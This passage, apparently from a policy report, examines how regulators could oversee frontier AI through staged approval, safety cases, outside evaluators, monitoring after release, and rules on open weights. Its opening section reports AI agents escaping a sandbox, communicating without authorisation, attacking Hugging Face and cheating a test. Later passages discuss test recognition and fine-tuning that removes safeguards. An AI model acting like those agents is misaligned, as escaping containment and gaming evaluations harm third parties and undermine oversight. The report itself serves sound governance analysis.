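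| California, SB 53 | Yes, for catastrophic risk from a large developer's frontier models | Partly. The framework covers internal use, but no combined estimate is necessary | No. The state only summarises incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes, as in California | Partly, as in California | No, though the new office could choose to |
| Illinois, SB 315 (frameworks from 2028) | Yes, as in California | Partly. An auditor also checks the company's controls | No, though the agency could choose to |
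| White House accord | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty |
| Britain | No general duty. Sector regulators may examine products | No | No |
| China, 2023 interim measures | Only as part of certain public services | No | No |

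## How could a regulator check a developer's work from training to release?

Under the three American state laws, a large developer publishes its risk assessment of a model when it releases the model. That can be too late, because a model can do harm while its developer is still training and testing it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped, found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another, and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted several days and eventually involved hundreds of agents, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR, which tests AI models, investigated the attack with Redwood Research. The agents were trying to cheat on the test,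 according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

A check at release could not have prevented this, because the recent incidents involved models that were not yet public (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Testing a single agent might also have missed the danger, since part of it came from the agents working together.

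An earlier check would have helped only if it had gone beyond paperwork. OpenAI could have truthfully told a regulator in June that it ran such tests in a sandbox (a closed computing environment), and the regulator might well have been satisfied. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out.

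One check before training would not have been enough either. On 20 September, while OpenAI was tightening its controls, a configuration mistake gave a model in training limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

### Approval in stages

Drug regulators already check products at several points before sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) uses 20 expert interviews and a literature review to examine how well the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) system would suit general-purpose models.

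The FDA requires more testing for riskier and newer products. The maker of a high-risk medical device agrees on a test plan with the agency, and must show that the device is safe and effective before testing it on people and again before selling it. The FDA can inspect a company's data and processes at will. The company bears the burden of proof, so a product with unclear evidence stays off the market. The American state laws, by contrast, let a developer release a model without anyone's approval.

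The institute recommends that developers notify a regulator of large training runs and get its approval before releasing the model. High-risk products built on the model would need a second approval. The incidents of 2026 are a reason to add checks during training and before internal use. Updates need a check too, because developers keep changing their models after release.

| Checkpoint | What the regulator asks for | Evidence | Possible decisions |
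|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Notice of the run, a test plan and conditions for stopping | Results from smaller models, and attempts to break out of the training environment | Start, start with conditions, or wait |
| During training | Test results at agreed points and a log of incidents | Tests of saved copies of the model, and drills that check the alarms | Continue, pause, or go back to an earlier copy |
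| Before internal use | A list of who will use the model, for what and with which tools | Records of its behaviour in training, and a trial with a few staff | Allow, limit the staff or tools, or keep the model in research |
| Before release | An argument that the model is safe enough for its expected uses, and an estimate of what it adds to the total risk | An outside audit, and a trial in realistic conditions | Approve, approve for vetted customers only, forbid open weights, or refuse |
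| At each major update | Everything that has changed since the last full assessment | The same tests on the old and new versions | Accept, retest in part, or repeat an earlier checkpoint |

**Before training**, there is no model to test, so the regulator can judge only the plan and the training environment. But if every developer notified it of large training runs, the regulator would know how many are under way at once, which no single company knows.

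The regulator would also need a way to decide which training runs to examine most closely. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports OpenAI's 30 November proposal that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. OpenAI wants to define the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is roughly as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

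OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from the company's internal code, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A regulator could solve the verification problem by testing every model on the same secret text, but it would still need other tests for reasoning.

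**During training**, a regulator can't watch every hour, so it must rely on the developer's alarms. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that early safety frameworks included plans for tests during training, but tests at fixed points don't catch an attack in progress. OpenAI has since extended its continuous monitoring. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) puts the extra computing power required at about 20% of that needed to run the monitored models.

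IT之家 reports that OpenAI can halt the output of its research jobs within 35 seconds of an order to stop. An incident could therefore last about an hour, with nearly all of that time spent noticing it and deciding what to do. These are the company's own figures, and a regulator could check them with unannounced drills. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar idea from other researchers, who would direct an AI system to sabotage a company's experiments and see whether the company's oversight catches it.

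Bodkin and colleagues worry that developers' staff may no longer understand what they are supervising, because AI now writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They propose "comprehension audits", in which an independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work that depends on it stops until they can. The evidence that staff are losing this understanding is indirect. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found more code and fewer human review comments per line, but those projects may differ from the big companies, and a reviewer can understand code without commenting on it. Still, trying the audit would cost fairly little.

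**Internal use** carries significant risk, even compared with public release. If 1,000 employees each gave a new model 50 tasks a day, and it attempted something dangerous in one task in a million, it would make about 18 dangerous attempts a year before any customer used it. Employees may also give it access that customers wouldn't, such as to the company's code and internal systems.

Rules that begin at public release don't cover what happens before it, and developers' own documents cover it unevenly. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. But *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models with High or Critical capability, and during development only for those with Critical capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian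 and EU rules, covers its released models but only some risks from internal use.

At the **release** checkpoint, the regulator should ask about the number of users, because this is when large-scale repeated use begins. The developer should also describe the changes it expects other firms to make to the model, as the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends.

**Updates** should count as major if they bring new tools, new groups of users or higher test scores. A model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable, for instance when its developer connects it to users' email. To prevent risk creep, each update should be compared with the last fully assessed version.

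A regulator that checks a model at five stages would do better to use different evidence at each stage than to repeat one evaluation. If each check has an independent 50% chance of catching a particular flaw, together they have a 97% chance. But if all five rely on the same test, and the model has learned to recognise that test, the combined chance may still be only 50%.

### Cost, delay and weak science

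The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that high costs could reduce the number of developers and benefit existing large companies. If a full assessment costs £5 million, a company with £10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue, while one with £20 million spends 25%. The institute suggests lighter requirements and more support for small companies with few users. That seems fair, though a regulator would still have to count the risk that many small companies' models add to the total.

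**Delay** is another drawback, since useful products arrive later, including some that are safer than those they replace. Developers have already accepted delays of a few weeks. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any security incident. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. A compulsory review would delay every developer within the regulator's reach, but not those abroad.

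The most serious objection is that the **science is weak**. A drug trial tests one treatment for one condition, and doctors mostly agree on what counts as recovery. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to test, and in 2023 the institute described risk modelling for these models as "poor or non-existent". Researchers have since built the cyber risk models described earlier, but their estimates are still too rough to set a precise pass mark, so approval could give the public false confidence. The regulator might also depend on the industry's own experts to interpret the results, which would make it easier for companies to influence the rules.

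This objection applies mostly to the checkpoint at release. Engineers can test fairly directly whether agents can get out of a test environment, or whether staff respond to an alarm within 30 minutes. It is much harder to predict how much harm 700 million users will do with a model. So a regulator may be able to make its best-supported decisions at the earlier checkpoints, which the law mostly neglects.

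### Frameworks, risk reports and safety cases

A regulator can examine three kinds of document. A safety framework sets out what a company promises to do about any model. A risk report describes the state of its models and safeguards at a particular date. A safety case gives the company's argument for one decision, such as starting a training run. The framework alone is not enough, because a regulator cannot tell from it whether the company is keeping its promises.

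**Risk reports** under the third version of Anthropic's policy come closest to assessing a whole company. Anthropic promises one every three to six months, covering all its public models together. A report includes an internal model only if the model's risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically.

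Each report must contain "an overall risk assessment", but the policy doesn't specify a method for combining the risks. The company assesses models individually or in groups of similar ones, and considers each threat separately before reaching an overall view. On its website, Anthropic (2026) describes the reports as quantifying risk "across all our deployed models", but the policy itself doesn't require a number. The reports also cover only catastrophic risks, so they are a good place for a regulator to look for dangerous combinations of models, but they won't show how much fraud or discrimination all the models cause together.

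The timing of Anthropic's risk reports limits their use as a checkpoint. When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff may use the model in the meantime. Outside reviewers formally receive a risk report only after the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy have approved it, although Anthropic says it will usually seek some outside feedback earlier. Outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it.

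Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, based on whether AI could replace its research staff or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. In November, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the acceleration threshold appeared to have been crossed already; the blogger thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If a regulator decided whether a model is highly capable, the company could not postpone the review by disagreeing.

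**Safety cases** come from older safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to decisions about developing a system, so a company could need one before the system is finished.

In a safety case for an AI model, a developer usually argues that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, that it is unlikely to try, or some combination of these. The first argument is the simplest, but it stops working as models become more capable. Once it does, a case for letting agents take a cybersecurity test might rest on three claims: the sandbox holds, monitors notice any escape, and staff can stop the agents in time. Suppose each claim independently has a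 95% chance of being true. If all three must be true, the case has an 86% chance of being right. If any one is enough, the chance of failure is only about 1 in 8,000, but that figure is meaningless if a single mistake could disable both the sandbox and the monitors. A written argument lets a regulator see whether the case needs all of its claims to be true or only one.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The proposal contains fairly specific safeguards, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises:

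- Check the training data, and don't reward the model for cheating.
- Track whether the model recognises tests, and set a level at which training must stop.
- Keep records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter later.
- Attack the sandbox repeatedly to find weaknesses.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the document, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the document in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

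These rules are sensible, and a regulator could adopt many of them. But they cover only reinforcement learning, not earlier training, internal use or release. All the managers with a veto also work for the company, so a shared commercial interest could influence all of them.

### How good are the frameworks?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by SaferAI researchers, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

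Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which means companies could close much of the gap without new science.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
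| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

The lowest figure in the last column is for analysing and evaluating risk, which a regulator would need most to estimate total risk. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored near zero on looking for risks nobody has identified yet, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

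The researchers scored companies' written commitments, so a score of 18% doesn't show how safe a company is in practice. A careless company with a detailed document would score higher than a careful one with a vague document. The scores also depend on how the researchers weighted the criteria, which follow an ideal framework that one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had helped to design. Some of the companies' frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since they were scored.

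Those changes are hard to follow. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of companies' frameworks. For eight of these revisions, the company had published some explanation of the changes. Zhu checked whether someone who read only that explanation would have learned of each material change. The companies failed to disclose 64% of these changes if a vague mention doesn't count as disclosure, and 30% if it does.

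For example, Google DeepMind's framework describes a level at which AI-driven acceleration of research would count as dangerous. The old version gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The new one referred only to "historical rates", and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Zhu found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share falls to 48% if the 173 new commitments are counted as changes too. Companies did not disclose 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. This doesn't prove that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write announcements may just be more interested in what is new.

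Language models did the first round of coding and the later checks, and Zhu, who designed the scheme, settled the disputes. The study's main weakness is that no other person checked the coding independently. The models' codings often differed from Zhu's on what counts as a vague mention, though the overall figures were similar.

Fixing this would take little work. California requires developers to justify material changes, and the EU's code requires them to explain how and why the framework changed, but neither requires a list of every change. Zhu suggests requiring one. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, though not of its largest. The EU's AI Office receives every signatory's updates, so its staff could also compare the versions themselves.

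### What outside assessors can and can't do

A regulator could send its own inspectors or rely on outside experts, but how much either can find out depends on their access. An assessor who receives only a finished model can test its answers but can't see whether staff ignored an alarm during training. Bodkin and colleagues note that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, covers access to systems and documents but doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people involved. Another proposal has four levels of assurance, and the second already calls for months of deep access and interviews with staff.

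METR's recent work at Anthropic shows what outsiders can learn with such access. Its researchers interviewed employees and analysed internal data from mid-August to late October 2026. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times. Nobody could have learned this from the public models alone. But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

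Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. Those are reasonable grounds for withholding the details from the public, but weaker grounds for withholding them from a regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality. That duty is one advantage public inspectors have over voluntary assessors.

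In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The work for METR's November report began earlier and is separate from the work of these **embedded evaluators**. By the end of November, the promises had led to signed agreements, but it was too soon to tell whether evaluators could change a company's decision.

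Anthropic agreed to give six METR employees access similar to its own risk assessment team's. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's permission, though Anthropic can require redactions in a few categories set in advance. Anthropic withholds user data, legal information and details of how it designs its models.

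OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine four claims, including that training didn't reward models for undermining their developers and that monitors would detect models trying to do so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

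In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord. Both claims could be true because the accord commits OpenAI to less than Altman promised.

**Independence** is hardest to secure when the company chooses and pays its assessors. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy that already ran a joint business group with the company, which is paying for the work directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment, but the companies it assesses give it free use of their models and, because the arrangement is voluntary, can stop inviting it.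 The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes a compulsory industry fee, which the regulator would use to hire assessors itself.

Finding experts may be harder than funding them. Suppose ten developers each make twelve major updates a year, and every update needs six assessors for four months, as Apollo's project did. About 40 assessments would be under way at any time, requiring 240 people. Britain's nuclear regulator had about 700 staff and its aviation regulator over 1,000 when the institute made its comparison, so a government could afford 240. But METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite having raised the money, and the companies want the same people. Regulators would probably have to reserve full assessments for a few models and train inspectors for simpler work, such as alarm drills.

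**Security** is harder to maintain when assessors have more access, because each person who can examine an unreleased model is another target for thieves. Having assessors work on the company's premises and computers reduces this risk, and so does withholding design details from them, as Anthropic does with METR. But an assessor who doesn't know how a model works may be unable to judge whether monitoring its reasoning will catch deception. A regulator could vet a few assessors for full access and give the others only what their tasks require.

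Most of these arrangements cover one company at a time. METR, however, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and earlier in 2026 it carried out a risk assessment involving those two companies, Google and Meta. That assessment covered dangers such as agents acting against their developers' intentions, not the total harm from all four companies' models. But an assessor with access to several companies could find out whether their models share a flaw or their safeguards fail in the same way. A regulator could require every developer to let its assessors report such findings to the regulator in confidence.

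## How can risk be brought down after release?

Outside assessors can find some faults before release, but most of the uses that make up the total risk happen afterwards, often in products the model's developer has never seen. To reduce that risk, a regulator first has to know how much people use the models and what goes wrong.

### What a regulator needs to see

Ziosi and colleagues describe three kinds of information about models in use.

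**Integration data** record which firms, sectors and countries use a model. A developer knows who pays for its API, but often not who those customers sell to. A hosting platform can count downloads of an open-weight model, but one download might serve a single student or a million customers. Anthropic and OpenAI publish anonymised summaries of use, and researchers piece together the rest from surveys, voluntary reports and public registers. Each company's summary covers only its own customers, and people who answer surveys may not know which model their software uses.

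**Application data** cover what people do with a product and how it responds. The firm that runs the product holds the logs and complaints but usually publishes little, partly because the logs contain private conversations. Users complain only about errors they notice, so a subtly wrong answer may go unreported.

**Incident data** record the harm itself. Hospitals, police forces and insurers each hold some of these data. Public collections, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, rely on voluntary reports and don't share a common format. They are more likely to include a death reported in the newspapers than ten thousand small billing errors.

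The three kinds are much more useful together. Suppose a hospital's app starts recommending wrong doses. The hospital knows about the doses, the app's maker knows which version was running, and the model's developer knows that it updated the model the day before. Someone has to combine all three to find the cause and warn other hospitals. Ziosi and colleagues list combining this information as an open problem, and note that most monitoring is still voluntary and fragmented.

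### Why incident counts are not rates

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

reported incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Counts of incident reports can misrepresent which model is more dangerous, because models differ in how many users they have and what share of their harms people report. Suppose a database has 100 reports about model A, which has 100 million users, and 20 about model B, which has 5 million (all figures are invented). A has one report per million users and B has four. If people report half of A's harms, because journalists watch it closely, and only a tenth of B's, the true numbers are 200 harms each. B is then 20 times as dangerous per user, even though A has five times as many reports.

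Reports of harm can also rise while a model gets safer. If use grows sixfold and the rate of harm halves, the number of harms triples. A regulator needs the rate to tell whether the model is getting safer and the count to tell how many people it hurts. The American state laws require developers to report serious incidents but not how much people use each model, so regulators get neither a rate nor a full count.

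### Which model caused the harm?

Harms that build up slowly are hard to attribute even with good data. Suppose 1,000 in every million people develop a certain mental illness each year, but 1,100 in every million heavy chatbot users do. If chatbots cause the whole difference, they harm 100 people per million heavy users. But for any one of the 1,100 patients, the chance that a chatbot was responsible is 100/1,100, or about 9%. A court that required proof on the balance of probabilities could reject every claim, though 100 of them were justified. If the patients had used several companies' chatbots, it would also be unclear which company to sue.

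Shared faults are also hard to attribute, because each firm sees only a few errors and these look like its own, as in the earlier example of hiring software. If a product uses one model to write answers and another to check them, both may have contributed to an error.

Developers can make some outputs traceable by adding a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern. A watermark can help show which model wrote a fraudulent email, but not whether months of conversation made someone ill. Watermarking also works poorly for open-weight models, because users can remove the watermark.

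Researchers could learn more from an experiment in which a developer gave a new version to a random half of its users and they compared the two groups. Each group would need about 1.6 million people to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1,000 and 1,100 cases per million at the usual 5% significance level. Only the largest companies have that many users. Researchers would also need health records and a good reason to expose people to a suspected harm.

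### Which controls reduce which kinds of accumulation?

| Control | Accumulation it mainly interrupts | Does it reach published weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Repeated use | Only before publication |
| Usage limits | Repeated use, especially large-scale misuse | No, though cloud companies could limit rented computing power |
| Changes to safeguards | Repeated use and shared faults | Only if users install the new version |
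| Withdrawal of a hosted model | Every kind of harm from that model's future use | No |
| Duties on downstream developers | Harm along the supply chain | Yes, where the regulator can find the developer |
| Protection for the targets of harm | Harm from many models, and damage that grows over years | Yes |

**Staged access** means releasing a model to a few users first and adding more as confidence grows. If a model fails once in 10 million uses, as in the earlier example, the rule of three says it takes about 30 million uses to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A model with 100 million uses a day reaches that number in about seven hours, while one restricted to a million uses a day takes a month. Both cause three failures on average over those 30 million uses, but the restricted model causes fewer while the problem is being investigated. If investigators need a week to find the cause,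 the restricted model causes 0.7 more failures on average in that week, and the unrestricted one causes 70.

Staged release works only if somebody notices the failures and the early users resemble the later ones, and carefully vetted companies may not be typical of later users. A one-month stage also can't reveal a harm that takes a year to develop. The evidence for staged release is mostly this kind of reasoning, plus examples of companies doing it. Tse and colleagues describe one example, Z.AI's release of its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. Security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then more people got access, and Z.AI published the weights last. Tse and colleagues don't report what problems were found in the early stages.

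**Usage limits** restrict how much one customer can do. A fraudster limited to 50 emails a day is less dangerous than one who can send thousands an hour. Limits can also make a model less capable, because many models solve harder problems when they have more computing power. But a limit per customer does little to reduce total use when 100 million people each stay within it, and a criminal can get around it by opening several accounts.

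Identity checks would make that harder. Cloud companies could also look for unusual patterns of computing. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) doubt that either would be enough alone, because identity checks may conflict with privacy rules and misuse may not need enough computing power to stand out. They think the methods look most promising together. For example, a company could inspect a customer's logs only after both a burst of computing and a warning from an automatic content filter. Nobody has yet investigated in depth whether this would be legal or affordable.

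**Changes to safeguards**, such as a better filter for dangerous requests, can protect all of a hosted model's users within hours, so they are the most direct remedy for a fault that thousands of products share. But a bad update spreads just as quickly, so developers should introduce updates in stages. Filters that judge one conversation at a time will also miss harm that builds up over many conversations.

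**Withdrawal** is the only one of these controls that reduces fraud, discrimination and privacy leaks together, because it ends all public use of the model. It is technically simple when the developer runs the model on its own servers, and OpenAI's ability to halt research jobs in 35 seconds suggests it can be fast. Withdrawal is harder when hospitals rely on the service, because they need a replacement. It may also increase total risk if users move to a less reliable model. Suppose the withdrawn model makes ten serious errors a day in 100 million uses. If 80 million of those uses move to a rival that makes errors twice as often, the rival will make 16 more errors a day, which exceeds the ten that withdrawal prevents. A regulator should therefore check where users will go before it orders a withdrawal, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

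**Protecting the targets** works whichever model an attacker uses. In the ransomware example, AI raised the expected damage from $10 million to $25.2 million a year. Suppose firms repair enough software flaws to cut the success rate from 7% to 5%, and keep good enough backups to halve the cost of each successful attack:

360 × 0.05 × $0.5 million = $9 million a year

The damage is now lower than before AI, without any change to the models. Protection can also help against the slow weakening of institutions that Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis describes, since better backups and emergency plans make it easier to recover from any shock. For biological weapons, Goemans and colleagues point to a US government plan under which federally funded researchers must order synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders.

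Potential victims often have to pay for this approach themselves, and small firms may not be able to. There is also no equivalent of a backup for someone whom hiring software unfairly rejects. Goemans and colleagues describe several promising programmes but give no measurements of how much AI-related harm those programmes have prevented.

### What experts think would work

Because there is so little direct evidence, specialists' expectations are useful. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts to assess 27 measures that developers of the largest models could take, and 76 completed the survey. They drew the measures from the literature and refined the list at a workshop.

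The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and harmful bias. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Eight measures did well on both questions. The table gives the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks.

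| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Independent audit of the model before deployment | 62–87% |
| Outside review of the company's tests | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Risk committees, internal auditors and similar structures | 59–79% |
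| Limits set by a third party that would halt development or deployment | 51–78% |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

At least 91% of the experts thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible. They had the most doubts about customer identity checks, which 9% called infeasible. Staged deployment was on the list but not among the top eight.

These percentages measure opinion, so even if 91% of experts agree that incident reporting would reduce a risk, the reduction could be small. Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. Measures will probably work less well in practice. The researchers didn't fully consider costs, so experts who agreed that a measure would work did not necessarily think it should be adopted.

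The sample also underrepresented industry, where only 8% of respondents worked, compared with 17% of those invited, and 29 more people started the survey without finishing it. Even in a random sample of 76, a result of 70% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the order of the top few measures means little. Because the survey covered only what developers can do, it can't show whether experts would rather spend the money on protecting the targets.

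Their comments are more useful for cumulative risk than the rankings. Several thought that audits alone might miss complex or long-term harms, and that emergency drills suited sudden crises better than slow damage to democracy. Some suggested comparing versions of a model while people use them, as social media companies do.

### Why published weights stay dangerous

A developer can't recall published weights because each copy is a file on somebody else's computer. A hosting platform can delete its own copy, but existing downloads will still work. The developer also can't see what people do with the downloaded weights, and any fix it releases helps only those who choose to install it.

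Safeguards inside the weights don't last well either. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and that researchers have defeated leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge with as few as ten unrelated training examples. Modifying the largest models takes expensive hardware and expertise, but once a skilled team has removed the safeguards and published the modified model, ordinary users can download it.

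The same weights can also become more capable as the tools around them improve. Goemans and colleagues describe a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters that matched larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, after researchers found a better way to combine its answers. People can also connect a model to other software or organise several copies into a team, and anyone can reuse these methods once they are public. A test at release therefore can't establish the most a model will ever be able to do.

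Suppose an open-weight model has a 1 in 500,000 chance of enabling a disaster in its first year. If the risk stays constant, the five-year total is about 1 in 100,000. If better tools double it every year, the total is:

(1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) / 500,000 = about 1 in 16,000

The developer has to decide before it knows whether the risk will rise or fall, and it can't change its mind later.

### How should developers release open weights?

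The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues is an attempt to make that decision more carefully. It comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower capability level than a hosted one, because more people can modify it and nobody can supervise them all.

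Before release, developers should try to make the model as dangerous as a well-resourced attacker could, including by training it on harmful material. They should then put it in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even for modified versions, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with restrictions, such as staged release or access for vetted researchers.
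- **Red:** the model crosses a fixed danger line, so the developer suspends the release. If the model is already public, other people have to reduce the harm.

The framework also recommends removing dangerous material from the training data, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. Models trained this way have resisted harmful retraining much better than models whose developers tried to remove the knowledge afterwards. However, a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

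Tse and colleagues say that whether a model is too dangerous depends partly on how well the "receiving society" can withstand the harm. This criterion seems hard to apply, because a developer can't publish weights in only one society. A model that is tolerable for a country with well-defended hospitals will also be available to people attacking hospitals elsewhere. A cautious developer would have to consider the most vulnerable places the model could affect, and the framework doesn't say how much those places should count. The framework also leaves out loss of control and systemic risks, because the researchers found no substantial evidence that open release makes them worse.

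There are good arguments against restricting open weights:

Research on how models work often requires access to the weights, and other scientists need the weights to check a developer's claims. Giving access only to vetted researchers would allow much of this work, but somebody has to choose them, and unknown people with good ideas may not get in.

Restricting access makes competition harder to preserve. Open weights let a small firm build a product without depending on one of a few large companies. This could reduce correlated failures if firms choose different models. If they all choose the same open model, they still share its faults, and there is no central operator to repair them.

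Defenders also benefit from open models. A hospital's security staff can run one on their own computers, adapt it to their systems and keep patient records on site. Whether this outweighs the help to attackers depends on which side makes better use of the model first.

These arguments are strong for most models, especially when similar ones are already available and the marginal risk is small. They are weaker for a model that could make a rare catastrophe much more likely, because delaying publication by a few months sacrifices some of the benefits, but publishing too early can't be undone. A regulator could reasonably require staged release for that small group and exempt the rest.

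### Who should answer for modified models?

Many modifications happen after the original developer has lost control or interest. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of which seem to be modified versions of others. A downstream developer can make a model more capable, remove its safeguards on purpose, or weaken them by accident while training it on harmless data. One study the paper cites found that most of the improvements it examined raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

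Even so, they found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models. This may be because the harm is rare or because it is hard to prove that a modification caused it. Journalists reporting on a deepfake, for instance, seldom say whether its maker had modified the model. The paper compares three ways to regulate modifications.

**Duties on downstream developers** could include registering, testing the modified model, restoring safeguards and reporting incidents. The regulator could then act against whoever made the dangerous change. But there are thousands of these developers, many of them small, and a firm that uses a model through an API may not be able to tell which safeguards it has broken.

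**Duties on the original developer** would fall mainly on a few rich companies. Regulators could require them to test likely modifications, vet customers before letting them retrain a model, and cut off those who remove safeguards. Several companies already do some of this. But they can't predict every modification, and researchers have used OpenAI's own service to retrain GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, without triggering the company's defences. Many of these duties are also impractical for open-weight models. A company responsible for every modification may forbid most of them, which would strengthen its hold on the market.

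**Guidance and liability** would avoid new regulation. Courts could make a developer pay for carelessness, including kinds that no legislator foresaw. But guidance is voluntary, and victims often can't get the information they need to prove what caused their injury. For slow harms, where there may be a 9% chance that a model caused any one case, liability would give developers little reason to be careful.

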